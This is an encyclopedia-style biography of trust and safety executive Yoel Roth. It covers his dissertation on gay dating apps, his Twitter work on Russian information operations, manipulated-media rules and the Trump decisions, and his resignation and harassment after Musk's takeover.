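# Yoel Roth: career from dating-app research to Twitter and Match Group

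## Doctoral research on gay dating apps and the move to Twitter (2011–2016)

Yoel Roth is an American trust and safety executive and researcher. He worked at Twitter until November 2022, eventually as head of trust and safety, then held research posts at UC Berkeley, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Pennsylvania. Since early 2024 he has led trust and safety at Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. His doctorate was also about dating apps, mainly Grindr. Launched in 2009 and used mostly by gay men, Grindr is a geosocial app, which shows users to one another based on how close they are.

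Trust and safety is the part of an online company that writes and enforces rules against abuse, fraud and other harm to users. Patja, Douek and Willner (2022), introducing a podcast episode for the legal publication Lawfare, describe the profession as the people who decide "what's fair game and what's not" on a platform. Much of the enforcement is content moderation, which means labelling, limiting or removing posts, and suspending accounts, under the platform's rules. A user may report a post, or software may flag it, and a moderator then compares it with the written rules. During his first months at Twitter, Roth removed a video of a person abusing a dog, and he remembers the button he clicked as saying "no". Hardly anybody would defend that video, but trust and safety staff also have to write rules for material whose harm is in dispute, and to advise engineers, before a feature launches,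 on how people might misuse it.

### Swarthmore, Annenberg and the choice of subject

Roth graduated from Swarthmore College in 2011 with highest honours in political science and a minor in film and media studies. In Swarthmore's *Listen*, the recording and transcript of a lecture he gave on campus in autumn 2016, his former teacher Patty White introduced him and recalled an independent study in which she had learned at least as much from him as he had from her. He went on to the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, where Sharrona Pearl supervised his doctorate.

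Roth has given two accounts of how he found his subject. In *Yoel Roth*, a podcast interview for the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, he traced it to the iPhone, which he had bought on the day it came out. He kept asking why Apple let some things into its App Store and kept others out. Then he read in Walter Isaacson's biography of Steve Jobs that Jobs disliked pornography and wanted to give iPhone owners freedom from it. Jobs's taste had become a rule for everyone who used the device, and Roth thought the legitimacy of that arrangement was worth studying.

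The other account comes from *What I Was Thinking As We Were Sinking*, an episode of This American Life first broadcast in April 2023. Roth told the reporter Casey Newton that he had once gone on a date for drinks with a man who turned out to work for the parent company of Manhunt, an early, sexually focused gay website. Manhunt allowed some kinds of nudity in some parts of the site, under convoluted rules, and a team of reviewers coded each picture red, yellow or green. The man said the reviewers were almost all straight women. Roth left thinking he had found his dissertation topic. Newton first places the date in Roth's college years but later says Roth was in graduate school, so it is uncertain when it happened. The two accounts are compatible, since the App Store had raised the question of who may set such rules, and the reviewers at Manhunt were applying them.

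### How an app turns a person into data

Roth's dissertation, *Gay Data* (2016), examines how bodies, identities and communities become data, and how people use that data to form and manage relationships. In the Swarthmore lecture, which draws on the same research, he gives the history. In the text-only forums of the late 1980s, and in chat rooms for more than a decade afterwards, strangers first asked "ASL?" (age, sex, location) and then had to describe themselves in their own words. In the early 2000s, Manhunt and its competitors replaced most of that writing with photographs and drop-down menus. Grindr kept the form-filling and added the phone's location, so the app opens to a grid of faces and torsos, nearest first. Each picture leads to a profile with a few sentences of text and fields such as age, height, weight, ethnicity and body type.

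One of those fields is for the user's "tribe", which he picks from a list that includes bear (roughly, a large and hairy man), daddy, discreet, geek and jock. In a chat room he might have described himself as heavy, bearded and rather shy, but here he can only choose a label. Roth compares this sorting with the hanky code of the 1970s, in which gay men in the United States wore coloured handkerchiefs to show what kind of sex they wanted. He argues that apps also actively help divide gay social life into ever smaller units, and he pointed to what other developers had built on the labels. Some outside tools would assign a man a tribe based on his measurements, or show him which types he could expect to meet in which city. Scruff, a rival app, showed users in real time what percentage of messages they answered from a given group, such as very hairy men aged 29 to 35.

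The theory in *Gay Data* is that three sets of forces shape what a person can express on such a service, sometimes pulling in different directions:

- Software and business set some of the limits. A profile has only the fields that its designers built, and an app has to satisfy the store that distributes it.
- Culture and subculture set others, through shared ideas about what a "bear" is or what belongs in a respectable profile.
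- Social and political preferences can pass for technical or commercial necessities when they are nothing of the kind.

The disguised preferences are the most original part of the scheme and the most relevant to content moderation. Users have little reason to contest a rule if they believe it follows from the software.

### Photographs, and who decides what they may show

Roth's best example is the rules on profile photographs. *No overly suggestive photos of any kind* (Roth, 2014), a paper for the Association of Internet Researchers' conference in Daegu, South Korea, compared the terms of service of Grindr, Scruff and Manhunt with what Apple and Google required of developers. Grindr and Scruff told users that the companies had no real choice, because the app stores would remove an app with more permissive rules. Joel Simkhai, then Grindr's chief executive, called reading the stores' vague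 guidelines "often a Talmudic exercise" and said Grindr had therefore interpreted them very conservatively.

Roth examined Apple's and Google's guidelines. Apple barred pornography and reserved the right to reject anything it believed to be "over the line". Google barred pornography, nudity and sexually explicit material. Both companies' rules were vague, but neither set prohibited everything that the gay services prohibited.

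Caution explains some of the difference. A company that cannot predict what Apple will reject has good reason to ban more than it must. Roth accepts that this chilling effect exists but denies that it is the whole explanation. Someone at the app company has to turn Apple's vague standard into the list of forbidden pictures that users see, and that involves a judgement about how gay men ought to present themselves. Calling the result a technical requirement hides the judgement and makes it harder for users to resist. Roth expanded the paper into a 2015 article, "No Overly Suggestive Photos of Any Kind", in *Communication, Culture & Critique*.

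A later episode at Scruff partly supports both the companies and Roth. In January 2019 the app banned underwear, jockstraps and bikini-style swimwear from main profile photographs. Its chief executive, Eric Silverberg, told users that the app stores had temporarily removed Scruff and that a permanent removal would have been devastating, according to the gay news site Towleroad (2019), so the danger was real. But in the same statement Silverberg removed references to hugging and kissing from the policy, explaining that only sexually suggestive embraces were likely to conflict with the stores' guidelines. Scruff's earlier wording had apparently been stricter than necessary, the kind of excess Roth had described five years before.

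### Bodies and places

Two other articles deal with location. *Locating the "Scruff Guy"* (Roth, 2014), published in the *International Journal of Communication*, opens with a phone message from "Johnny". The recipient sees a bearded, muscular man in a black shirt and learns that he is 29, six feet tall, 188 pounds, white and 33 miles away. Roth uses Scruff to dispute the idea that online life is disembodied and placeless. Users of a geosocial app look at bodies and places they can reach offline, and the app overlays its network of profiles on their physical surroundings. He concludes that theories of digital media need a new account of how body, space and screen are related.

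*Zero Feet Away* (Roth, 2016) considers the ethics of such maps. In this six-page essay for a special issue of the *Journal of Homosexuality* on "Mapping Queer Bioethics", Roth asks whether apps like Grindr and Scruff simplify, complicate, or merely expose the ways in which queer people have long been connected. Researchers have since built a small academic field around such apps. Andrew Shield calls it "Grindr Studies", and his survey of the field cites the essay among its early contributions.

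### What Roth wanted designers to change

*Gay Data* also gives practical advice to designers, developers and advocates. Roth first recommends open-ended interfaces that let people describe themselves instead of choosing from a preset list. Shield quotes Sharif Mowlabocus, who wrote a 2010 book on gay men's digital culture and had similarly argued that written self-descriptions convey cultural differences that a label like "Asian-American" flattens. But removing the menus would not have removed the hostility between users. Roth called a later chapter "No Fats, No Femmes, No Privacy", and the first half of that title is a phrase that men typed into the open text box of their profiles to turn others away.

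He also asks companies to state their policies clearly and give the reasons for them. For the photograph rules, that would mean telling users which restrictions came from Apple and which from Grindr's staff, so they could complain to whoever made the decision.

Roth's remaining recommendation is "data sovereignty", meaning that people should keep control of their information for as long as it exists. He told the Swarthmore audience that Grindr had two million daily users in 196 countries, who in 2015 exchanged 70 million messages and five million photographs a day. Some of those users lived in Russia and Iran, where Roth regarded the app's presence as both a benefit and a security risk, since the photographs and distances that help men meet can also help other people locate them.

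### The passage on users under 18

A passage on teenagers' use of Grindr, an app for adults, later became by far the best-known part of Roth's 300-page dissertation. He discusses three assault cases in which adult users had met minors through the app, and says the public accounts all described predatory older men and naive teenagers who had stumbled into the wrong place. He asks whether the assaults might have happened without Grindr. In his view, the coverage left out that gay social networking might be "a crucial social outlet" for gay, bisexual and questioning youth. The chat rooms that had served gay teenagers in the early 2000s had mostly disappeared, replaced by general services such as Facebook and Snapchat.

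Roth's own proposal is short and hedged. He concedes, in a passage The Independent quoted, that Grindr "may well be too lewd or too hook-up-oriented" to be safe for teenagers. Because teenagers use it anyway, he wants companies to devise safety strategies that suit the various uses of such platforms, "including, possibly, their role in safely connecting queer young adults", and not only disclaim legal responsibility or try to drive all teenagers out.

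Roth does not propose lowering Grindr's age limit, recommend the app as it stood to teenagers, or defend sexual contact between adults and minors. His argument is still open to criticism because "young adults" here plainly includes people under 18, he calls driving teenagers out a worse response than disclaiming liability, and he does not say how a company would keep them apart from the adults. His words could mean a separate service for teenagers or better protection for those already on the app. Nightingale greatly simplified his argument in *UPenn deletes disgraced Twitter exec Yoel Roth's PhD dissertation*. She wrote in the headline that Roth had argued minors should have access to sex apps, although her article quoted his sentence about Grindr being too lewd for them. Elon Musk, by then Twitter's owner, made a similar charge in December 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk steps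 up attacks on Twitter's former safety head*.

### Twitter, 2014 and 2015

Roth first worked at Twitter in the summer of 2014, as an intern in San Francisco. He was a graduate student who had come to hate his dissertation and wanted three months away from it, and this was the only internship he applied for. He researched safety, sat in on policy debates and moderated posts.

The work Roth remembers best began with a user protest over Twitter's handling of safety, though he has forgotten what set it off. He downloaded thousands of the protesters' tweets, sorted them into categories he devised, and sent his manager the twenty most common themes. Most of the complaints were about the product rather than the rules, such as how blocking or search worked. That Friday the chief executive, Dick Costolo, told a staff meeting that the company would act on the analysis. Roth says that over the next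 few months, one feature after another from his spreadsheet appeared on the site. He recounted this from memory years later to a former Twitter colleague, and his account doesn't establish how many of those features Twitter had already planned.

Roth returned to Twitter full time in 2015. Newton gives that year, and it fits Roth's statement at Swarthmore in late November 2016 that he had been doing his current work for a year and a half. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Alum Yoel Roth (Ph.D. '16) to Study Trust and Technology* dates his Twitter career from the 2014 internship, which is why some accounts have him starting a year earlier.

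Roth's doctorate is officially dated 2016. Penn's catalogue and Annenberg's class list both give that year, and a fuller copy of the record for *Gay Data* has a copyright stamp of 29 November 2016. Some biographies say 2015, possibly because White said in her introduction that he had finished in four years, and he had left Swarthmore in 2011. He probably completed the work in 2015, before the university's formal date.

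His first permanent job was as a program manager on the Product Trust team. He reviewed new features with the people building them, looking for ways they could be used for harassment or child sexual exploitation. He also wrote policy for Twitter's APIs, which let outside companies and developers collect data from the service. Few colleagues paid much attention to API policy, but it was closely related to his argument about data sovereignty, because people who post for one audience seldom know who else is collecting what they write. In the weeks before the Swarthmore lecture, the press had reported that police departments were using Twitter data to track protesters. Roth told the students that it was his job to prevent this.

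## Site integrity and content rules at Twitter (2016–October 2022)

In 2018 Roth went from reviewing new features to heading site integrity, where he dealt mostly with people already misusing the service. The site integrity team, part of Twitter's larger trust and safety department, handled spam, platform manipulation, election security and misinformation. It wrote and enforced rules and investigated who was behind suspicious networks of accounts. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Yoel Roth, Twitter*, he also remained responsible for API access.

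Roth took over all of trust and safety in May 2022, according to the dates on his LinkedIn page, which Heavy quoted. On that page he described an organisation of "more than 120" policymakers, threat investigators, data analysts and operations specialists. Poynter (2023), which published an interview he gave at a fact-checking conference in Seoul, reported 220 people working on content moderation, integrity and platform security. Roth said in the interview that about 200 people had reported to him directly or through others, so Poynter's figure seems to cover everyone under him, and the LinkedIn figure perhaps only the four kinds of specialist he listed. He added that the count could reach several thousand if it included engineers, designers and the contract workers who review posts.

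### Russian accounts and the public archive

An information operation is a coordinated attempt, often by a state, to influence public debate through deceptive accounts. Roth led the Twitter team that uncovered Russia's operation around the 2016 US election, as he told Congress in *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD* (2023). He remembered his rage at accounts like "Pamela Moore" and "Crystal Johnson", which posed as Americans from Wisconsin and New York but had St Petersburg phone numbers. Outsiders could not see those numbers, and in *Information operations on Twitter* (Roth, 2019) he warned researchers that public signals, such as an account's stated location or how often it tweeted, could not prove that a state was running it.

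The team's rules concerned conduct, not opinion. In a radio interview, WVTF's *Twitter Head Of Site Integrity On Fighting Election Disinformation* (March 2020), Roth said that a candidate's supporters could organise and post as they liked, but that it would be coordinated manipulation if each of them set up ten accounts to do it.

In October 2018, Twitter published its evidence, releasing the tweets of 3,841 accounts affiliated with Russia's Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" that ran fake accounts, and of 770 accounts that may have originated in Iran. Roth wrote the announcement with Vijaya Gadde, later Twitter's chief legal officer. Together the accounts had posted more than 10 million tweets and two million images, videos and broadcasts, the earliest in 2009. Twitter later conceded that, even with its private data, it had misidentified 228 accounts as Russian, and said it now connected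 them with Venezuela.

In January 2019 Twitter added to the archive 2,617 accounts with possible Iranian origins, 1,196 from an apparently state-backed campaign inside Venezuela, and several smaller sets. By June 2019 the archive held more than 30 million tweets and over a terabyte of media, and thousands of researchers had downloaded data from it. That month Roth announced six more sets, with 4,779 accounts from Iran, 130 from Spain, 33 from Venezuela and four from Russia. A year later the archive covered more than 54,000 accounts and 160 million tweets from over 15 countries, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Information Operations With Twitter Data Launch Event* (2020).

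Twitter suspended accounts for manipulation regardless of who ran them, but published their tweets only when it had clear, verifiable links to a state-affiliated actor. The Spanish accounts did not fit this standard well, since Twitter tied them to a Catalan political party.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, analysed the first release. According to the Los Angeles Times, it found that the Internet Research Agency had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially in late 2014 and early 2015, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Ben Nimmo, a senior fellow at DFRLab, concluded that the operation had begun as a tool of domestic repression and only later targeted the United States. In English, the accounts took both sides of American arguments. After the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, one called for gun-free zones while another complained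 about "this whole anti gun thing" under the same hashtag. The Iranian accounts mostly promoted their government's views, and a third of their posts directed readers to a single website.

The researchers wrote in DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* that the operations did not appear to have influenced public debate much outside the United States, and that they had no evidence of large-scale changes in political behaviour from the posts alone. The Russians kept posting, however. In a companion analysis, DFRLab counted more than 43,000 tweets and retweets from the troll farm after the start of November 2017.

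The archive also left out what Twitter was afraid to attribute. In a September 2023 essay, which Portside reposted as *Trump Attacked Me. Then Musk Did. It Wasn’t an Accident*, Roth recalled a propaganda campaign that Twitter had traced to a branch of the Indian military. The company's lawyers warned that its staff in India could face sedition charges and possibly the death penalty. Twitter disclosed the campaign more than a year later, without naming the Indian government. No law required it to disclose anything. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits*, a scholarly paper on the reporting that platforms began in 2017, warns that such disclosures may become "isolated accidents of history".

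### The rule on synthetic and manipulated media

Twitter used the term "synthetic and manipulated media" for images, audio or video altered or fabricated with AI or ordinary editing. It published a draft rule on such media for comment in November 2019. Roth and Ashita Achuthan, a product manager, announced the final version on 4 February 2020, and enforcement began on 5 March.

Roth and Achuthan reported more than 6,500 responses, from a survey and from tweets with a dedicated hashtag. Over 70 per cent of respondents said it would be unacceptable for Twitter to do nothing about misleading altered media, and nearly nine in ten would accept warning labels. Respondents were more divided over removal. In the United States, 55 per cent would accept the removal of all such media, but more than 90 per cent of respondents overall supported removal where the content was clearly intended to cause certain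 kinds of harm. In line with these responses, the final rule usually called for labels and used removal for harm.

These people had chosen to respond, so the percentages don't describe Twitter users in general, although Roth and Achuthan wrote as if they did. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. According to the human rights group WITNESS (2020), the questionnaire asked how far people agreed with statements such as "Twitter has a responsibility to remove misleading altered media".

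Under the rule, moderators first checked whether a recording had been altered, looking for edits that changed its composition, sequence, timing or framing, added or missing sound or pictures, and fabricated footage of real people. The full policy listed splicing and slowing down among the changes Twitter was most likely to act on. Retouched photos and colour correction did not count. If Twitter could not tell whether a clip had been altered, it might not act.

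They then considered whether the user had shared the material deceptively. They checked the tweet, the file's metadata, the user's profile and any linked websites for signs that the user was passing off a fake as real or openly presenting it as fake.

Finally they judged whether the post was likely to cause serious harm. The policy listed threats to physical safety, the risk of mass violence or civil unrest, and threats to people's privacy or their ability to speak and take part in civic life, such as stalking or voter suppression. The likely results, from the policy and from 9to5Mac's *Twitter announces new policy to label or ban ‘synthetic and manipulated media’* (2020), were these:

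| What moderators found | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Significant alteration only | Possible label |
| Alteration and deceptive sharing | Label |
| Alteration and likely serious harm | Label, with removal possible |
| Alteration, deceptive sharing and likely serious harm | Removal |

Twitter's text was inconsistent about whether to remove harmful media that nobody had shared deceptively. Under one passage, likely harm was enough for removal, but another required all three findings. A label usually came with a warning to anyone about to like or retweet the post, reduced visibility, and a link to an explanation. Users could appeal.

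On a call with reporters, Roth applied the rule to a well-known video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that had circulated in May 2019, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. Slowing it down was a significant alteration, and a user who presented it as genuine was sharing it deceptively. But Roth did not think it likely to cause serious harm, so Twitter would label it and leave it up, according to Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020). He also said on the call that moderators could remove a tweet containing the video if the accompanying words suggested likely harm, as Sophos' *Twitter bans deepfakes but only those likely to cause harm* reported. Twitter did not apply the rule retroactively, so a doctored Pelosi video that Trump had already shared stayed unlabelled.

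Facebook had announced a narrower ban a month earlier. It covered only misleading videos made with AI, so it didn't apply to the Pelosi video, which was made without it. In *Twitter will label, remove ‘deepfake’ videos under new policy*, Wagner (2020) quoted Roth as saying that his policy was to "look at the outcome, not how it was achieved".

Judging outcomes left moderators with a lot of discretion. The Next Web's *Twitter’s new manipulated media rules leave a lot of gray area* (2020) objected that it was unclear how much weight a caption, profile or link would carry, and that Twitter had a poor record of understanding context. Fact-checkers also post doctored clips to debunk them, and a careless moderator might remove those too. Other critics thought the Pelosi video had seriously harmed her reputation, but Twitter's list of harms did not include reputational damage. By April 2023, after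 Roth had left, Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) included "widespread confusion on public issues", a test the Pelosi video might well have met.

### The label on Trump's mail-ballot tweets

In May 2020 Twitter introduced labels for misleading posts about COVID-19. On 26 May it applied one to Donald Trump's tweets for the first time. He had called mail-in ballots "fraudulent" and predicted that "mail boxes will be robbed". Twitter added a link reading "Get the facts about mail-in ballots" under two of his tweets, as PBS's *In a first, Twitter adds ‘get the facts’ warning to Trump tweets* reported. The link led to a page of news stories about the claims.

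Twitter gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Its press office said the tweets did not violate its standards but contained potentially misleading information, according to PolitiFact's *Fact-checking Trump, Twitter enters uncharted water*. Its safety account said it had applied the label as part of enforcing its civic integrity policy, which bars interfering in elections, because the tweets could confuse voters about how to get a ballot. The Western Journal's *Twitter CEO Tries To Explain Labeling Trump's Tweets* quoted that statement, objected that fraud with mail-in ballots was a real danger, and cited a 2012 New York Times article on absentee ballots. Myrna Pérez, a voting-rights lawyer at the Brennan Center, told BuzzFeed News there was no evidence that mail-in ballots would increase fraud. Senator Josh Hawley argued that companies that "editorialize" should lose the protection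 of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Much of the anger was directed at Roth personally. A New York Post reporter circulated his old tweets, including one about "ACTUAL NAZIS IN THE WHITE HOUSE". On 27 May Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser, gave out his Twitter handle on *Fox & Friends*, according to Fortune's *Trumpists declare war on Twitter* (2020). The Post put him on its cover the next day. Trump called him a "hater" and held up the cover while signing an executive order on social media. Thousands of people harassed Roth online for months, and some called for him to be jailed or killed.

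A Twitter spokesperson defended Roth by saying that he was not responsible for the fact-check, and Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, took responsibility himself. According to BuzzFeed News' *Trump’s Campaign And Fox News Are Attacking A Twitter Employee*, Twitter said that an outside organisation had reported the tweets, the trust and safety team had decided on the label, and senior executives had then been told. Roth has since described a larger role for himself. "I did that myself," he said of the label in June 2023, and in his September essay he wrote that his team had made the decision. He may have meant in June only that he applied a label others had agreed on. Either way, Twitter had played down his involvement while he was under attack.

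The critics inferred from his tweets that he could not judge Trump fairly. Roth replied that the tweets were careless jokes, not his opinions, and that he had posted the ones on the Post's cover as a student with a tiny following. The White House tweet, at least, almost certainly came after his student years, because BuzzFeed News described the circulated tweets as three years old, and by 2017 he had worked at Twitter for about two years. The tweets show that he disliked Trump, which is a fair reason to want other people involved in such decisions, but they don't settle whether the label was right.

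### The New York Post's Hunter Biden story

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the election, the New York Post published emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The paper had obtained them from Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, who had received them from the owner of a Delaware repair shop. Twitter blocked links to the articles. Users who had already shared them, including the Post, could not tweet again until they deleted those tweets.

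Roth had written the hacked materials policy that Twitter applied. Twitter introduced it in 2018 in response to the "hack-and-leak" of the 2016 campaign, when Russian military intelligence stole Democratic emails and had them published. The policy barred users from posting hacked documents or linking to them. People could discuss a hack, but a news article that reproduced the documents broke the rule, as Kelner (2020), a lawyer for Twitter, explained to the Federal Election Commission.

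Since 2023 Roth has consistently said he opposed the block, but he has given two versions of what he wanted instead. In his written testimony that February, he said he had recommended keeping the articles out of Twitter's recommendations and algorithmic amplification while the company tried to learn more. In June he told the audience in Seoul that the material had clearly leaked, but he had seen too little evidence of a hack. "My recommendation to my boss was, we shouldn't take action on this," he said, according to Poynter.

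The versions agree if "action" meant enforcing the hacked materials policy, which, unlike the rule on manipulated media, did not provide for limiting amplification. Read literally, they conflict, because quietly limiting the spread of a newspaper's story is an action. Roth wrote in a message at the time that the story "isn't clearly violative" of the policy, "nor is it clearly in violation of anything else", which is evidence that he opposed the block. Representative Andy Biggs read the message aloud at the 2023 hearing, and Nightingale quoted it in *Former Twitter exec Yoel Roth ADMITS Hunter Biden laptop story*.

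Kelner gave a different impression in his letter, which relied on a sworn declaration by Roth. He wrote that Roth's team had preliminarily determined that the material could have come from hacking and that Roth had escalated the matter, but he did not mention any disagreement that day. He also called the unredacted email addresses and phone numbers a "clear violation" of Twitter's separate rule on private information. Kelner was defending the company against a legal complaint, so the message sent at the time is better evidence of what Roth thought.

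Republicans blamed the FBI as well as Twitter. The House Judiciary Committee (2024), under a Republican majority, argued that the bureau had spent months preparing platforms to dismiss the story as Russian disinformation, although it had authenticated the laptop nearly a year earlier. Roth's declaration partly supports this. He swore that federal agencies had warned of hack-and-leak operations in meetings, where he had also heard rumours of one involving Hunter Biden. The Daily Wire reported that he later told Congress this did not mean the FBI had named Biden. He also testified that the officials he dealt with had acted with integrity. The warnings affected his team's first assessment, since Kelner gave them as one of its grounds, but they did not lead Roth to recommend the block.

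The Republican National Committee complained that the block was an illegal corporate contribution to Biden's campaign. In its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021), the Federal Election Commission found no reason to believe that it was and accepted that Twitter had a commercial motive. The commission did not rule on whether the block was a good decision. Twitter had acknowledged its error within about a day and soon narrowed the policy to material shared by hackers or groups associated with them, with labels for posts by others. Roth called the block a mistake that came from trying not to repeat 2016.

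### The ban on Trump

Twitter had done almost nothing to moderate Trump for most of his presidency. It had introduced a way to leave a politician's rule-breaking post up behind a warning, but had not used it on Trump because, Roth said, "we were terrified". He compared the May 2020 label to a dam breaking. Between election day and 6 January 2021, the company acted on more than 140 of Trump's posts under the civic integrity policy.

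When Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January, Roth wanted to ban Trump immediately over his posts. The trust and safety team recommended a ban, citing several tweets, including one attacking Vice President Mike Pence, but Dorsey overruled the team. Twitter made Trump delete three tweets and locked him out for 12 hours. After he returned and, in Roth's view, broke the rules again, Twitter banned him on 8 January.

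Roth has drawn opposite conclusions about whether the attacks on him in 2020 made Twitter more timid. In June 2023 he said that the strategy of attacking him "wasn't effective" and cited the 140 posts. By September he was writing that it had worked, citing Dorsey's refusal to ban Trump on 6 January. Both could be partly true, since a company may label more posts and still hesitate over a ban. But Roth does not show that Dorsey refused because he feared further attacks.

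Critics thought Twitter improvised its moderation decisions. Matt Taibbi, one of the journalists to whom Elon Musk later gave internal documents known as the Twitter Files, called Roth, Gadde and their colleagues a "high-speed Supreme Court of moderation" that ruled by guesses and gut calls, even in cases involving the president. Roth answers that for months a team had compared Trump's posts with the written rules and made written recommendations, which several other people reviewed. He concedes that making decisions was "never Twitter's strong suit". Roth's account does not rule out Taibbi's complaint, because reviewers who follow a procedure can still disagree about what a vague rule means, as Twitter's staff did on 6 January.

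Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, objected to Twitter having the power to ban a president. Roth said he agreed with her that this was a terrifying amount of power for a social media company to have, but he thought preventing violence had to outweigh the public's interest in reading a president's posts. Asked why Twitter had not banned other leaders who stirred up trouble, he said it should judge everyone by the same written policies, and that imperfect policies had sometimes left it unable to deal with clearly harmful conduct.

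### Crisis misinformation and the research consortium

In May 2022 Roth announced Twitter's new crisis misinformation policy. It covered false claims about emergencies such as wars and natural disasters, and Twitter applied it first to the war in Ukraine. The company would stop recommending posts that credible sources had shown to be false, and would put the most harmful behind a warning. This was close to the intermediate step that Roth, according to his written testimony, had wanted for the Post story.

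On 22 September he announced that researchers could apply to join the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. The consortium extended the idea of the 2018 archive, which covered state-backed accounts, to Twitter's own decisions. Twitter planned to give hundreds of researchers data on areas such as misinformation. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter five weeks later, and by January 2023 Reuters had reported that the programme had stalled.

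## Resignation, public attacks and research posts (from October 2022)

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and began firing its top executives the next day. Roth stayed for another two weeks and spent much of that time trying to find out whether he now reported to Musk. He could not check the corporate directory because Musk had told staff to turn it off. In a June 2023 interview with Poynter, Roth said he was "pretty sure" Musk had been his boss.

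Roth had wanted to stay at Twitter through two elections, the Brazilian runoff on 30 October and the US midterms on 8 November. Brazil worried him more because President Jair Bolsonaro had used social media to attack the country's electoral courts, and Roth feared calls for protest could end in violence. Musk surprised him in their first conversation by readily agreeing that Twitter must not cause violence there. Roth still gave Musk credit for this in 2023, after Musk had turned on him.

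Meanwhile, a coordinated trolling campaign was filling Twitter with racist posts. Roth publicly explained the campaign and released enforcement figures when hardly any other senior executive was talking, according to Engadget's *Twitter’s former head of safety says platform is less safe*. Musk publicly backed him. After mass layoffs, Roth said content moderation had been cut less severely than the rest of the company. On 9 November he joined Musk for an hour-long live audio event meant to stop advertisers from leaving. More than 100,000 people listened, including representatives of Adidas and Chevron. KRDO reported that Roth sounded optimistic about Twitter's plans to fight hate speech.

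Roth resigned the day after vouching for Musk's Twitter in front of advertisers. The timing was less abrupt than it must have looked to them, since both elections were over. In an essay soon afterwards, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Penn says access to former Twitter employee’s thesis was ‘mistakenly closed off’* (2022), he wrote that Musk had made clear he would be "calling the shots", and that a company whose policies came "by edict" had little need for a trust and safety department.

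He soon became openly critical. At a Knight Foundation event on 29 November, he said colleagues had warned Musk about the plan to sell verification badges, which went badly wrong. He had tweeted after the takeover that Twitter was by some measures safer. Asked whether he still thought so, he said no, because the company no longer had enough people for safety work, according to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022). By June 2023 he was calling Twitter's trust and safety programme "nonexistent" and believed only one of his twelve direct reports was still there.

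### Three limits that did not hold

Roth's resignation essay appeared in the New York Times on 18 November 2022. He argued that advertisers, regulators and app stores would limit what Musk could do, however much power Musk had inside the company. In June 2023 Roth revisited the three limits and said he had been wrong about them.

Roth had reasoned that nobody trying to run a profitable company would drive away its advertisers, but Musk had done so. He had expected European regulation to act as a backstop, but Twitter had withdrawn from the EU's code of practice on disinformation. He had also thought Apple or Google would step in if the service became too toxic. Shortly after the essay came out, Musk said that Apple had threatened to remove Twitter from the App Store. He then went for a walk with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, at Apple's headquarters, and by the following summer Apple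 was advertising heavily on Twitter. Roth concluded that the company had "trampled those limits at every turn".

He was perhaps too hard on himself about two of these predictions. Advertisers left, as he had expected, but he wrongly assumed that Musk would change course to win them back. The disinformation code was voluntary, so Twitter was still bound by European law after leaving it. His prediction about the app stores is the more interesting failure, because he seems to have expected Twitter to share the fear of removal that had made Grindr cautious.

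### The dissertation and the threats

Matt Taibbi published the first instalment of the Twitter Files on 2 December 2022. Roth appeared throughout, and threats against him followed. On 10 December Musk shared some of Roth's old tweets and an excerpt from his dissertation, claiming that Roth had endorsed children's access to adult services. According to TheWrap, the same excerpt included the remark that Grindr might be too "lewd" for users under 18.

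In one of the tweets that critics used against him, from 2010, Roth asked whether high school students could "ever meaningfully consent" to sex with their teachers. Nightingale noted that the tweet linked to a Salon article on that subject. Roth posed the article's question without answering it, so the tweet is poor evidence of what he believed.

On 12 December, O'Sullivan reported for CNN in *Former top Twitter official forced to leave home due to threats* that Roth had fled his home. Roth later told Congress that Musk's "defamatory allegation" had led directly to a wave of homophobic and antisemitic threats, very few of which Twitter removed. The Daily Mail then published where he lived, and he had to sell the house. He also said the Twitter Files had exposed much more junior employees, some as far away as Manila, to equal or worse harm. Strangers had published their personal details and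 threatened their families. In September 2023, Mediaite's *Ex-Twitter Executive and Family Live in 'Hiding' With 'Armed Guards'* reported on an essay in which he described the effects on his household.

On the day Musk circulated the excerpt, the dissertation disappeared from ScholarlyCommons, one of two sites where the University of Pennsylvania makes its doctoral work available. The site displayed a notice that it had been withdrawn. Penn said someone had closed off access by mistake, which triggered the software vendor's standard message. The university restored the dissertation within days and never retracted it. Retraction Watch asked how the mistake had happened but got no answer, so the timing remains unexplained.

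Roth calls the failure to deal with harassment "the original sin of social media". In Seoul he explained why he thinks companies find it so hard. Moderators will ban an account that posts ten insults at the same person, but if ten accounts post one insult each, banning them all would mean banning people for one rude remark. He wants companies to look for organised harassment the way they already look for state-run networks, by examining how accounts act together. He praised Meta for adopting such a policy and said Twitter had not yet adopted one when Musk bought the company.

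### The FBI and the 2023 hearing

James Comer, the incoming Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Roth on 6 December 2022 asking him to testify. Comer wanted to know why Twitter had blocked the New York Post's Hunter Biden story "even when you questioned the rationale" (House Oversight Committee, 2022). Roth's lawyers told him not to respond, and a subpoena followed. He had needed two months to find those lawyers, because most big firms already worked for big technology companies and could not represent him.

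The hearing took place on 8 February 2023. *The Cover Up* (2023), a press release issued the same day by the House Oversight Committee's majority, alleged that Twitter under Roth and two colleagues had coordinated extensively with the FBI. Members based this on emails in the Twitter Files. Jim Jordan pointed out that an FBI agent, Elvis Chan, had sent Roth ten documents the night before Twitter blocked the Post's story, and had proposed temporary security clearances for Twitter staff ahead of the election. Russell Fry read out a message in which Roth told a colleague he was "definitely not meeting with the FBI. I swear."

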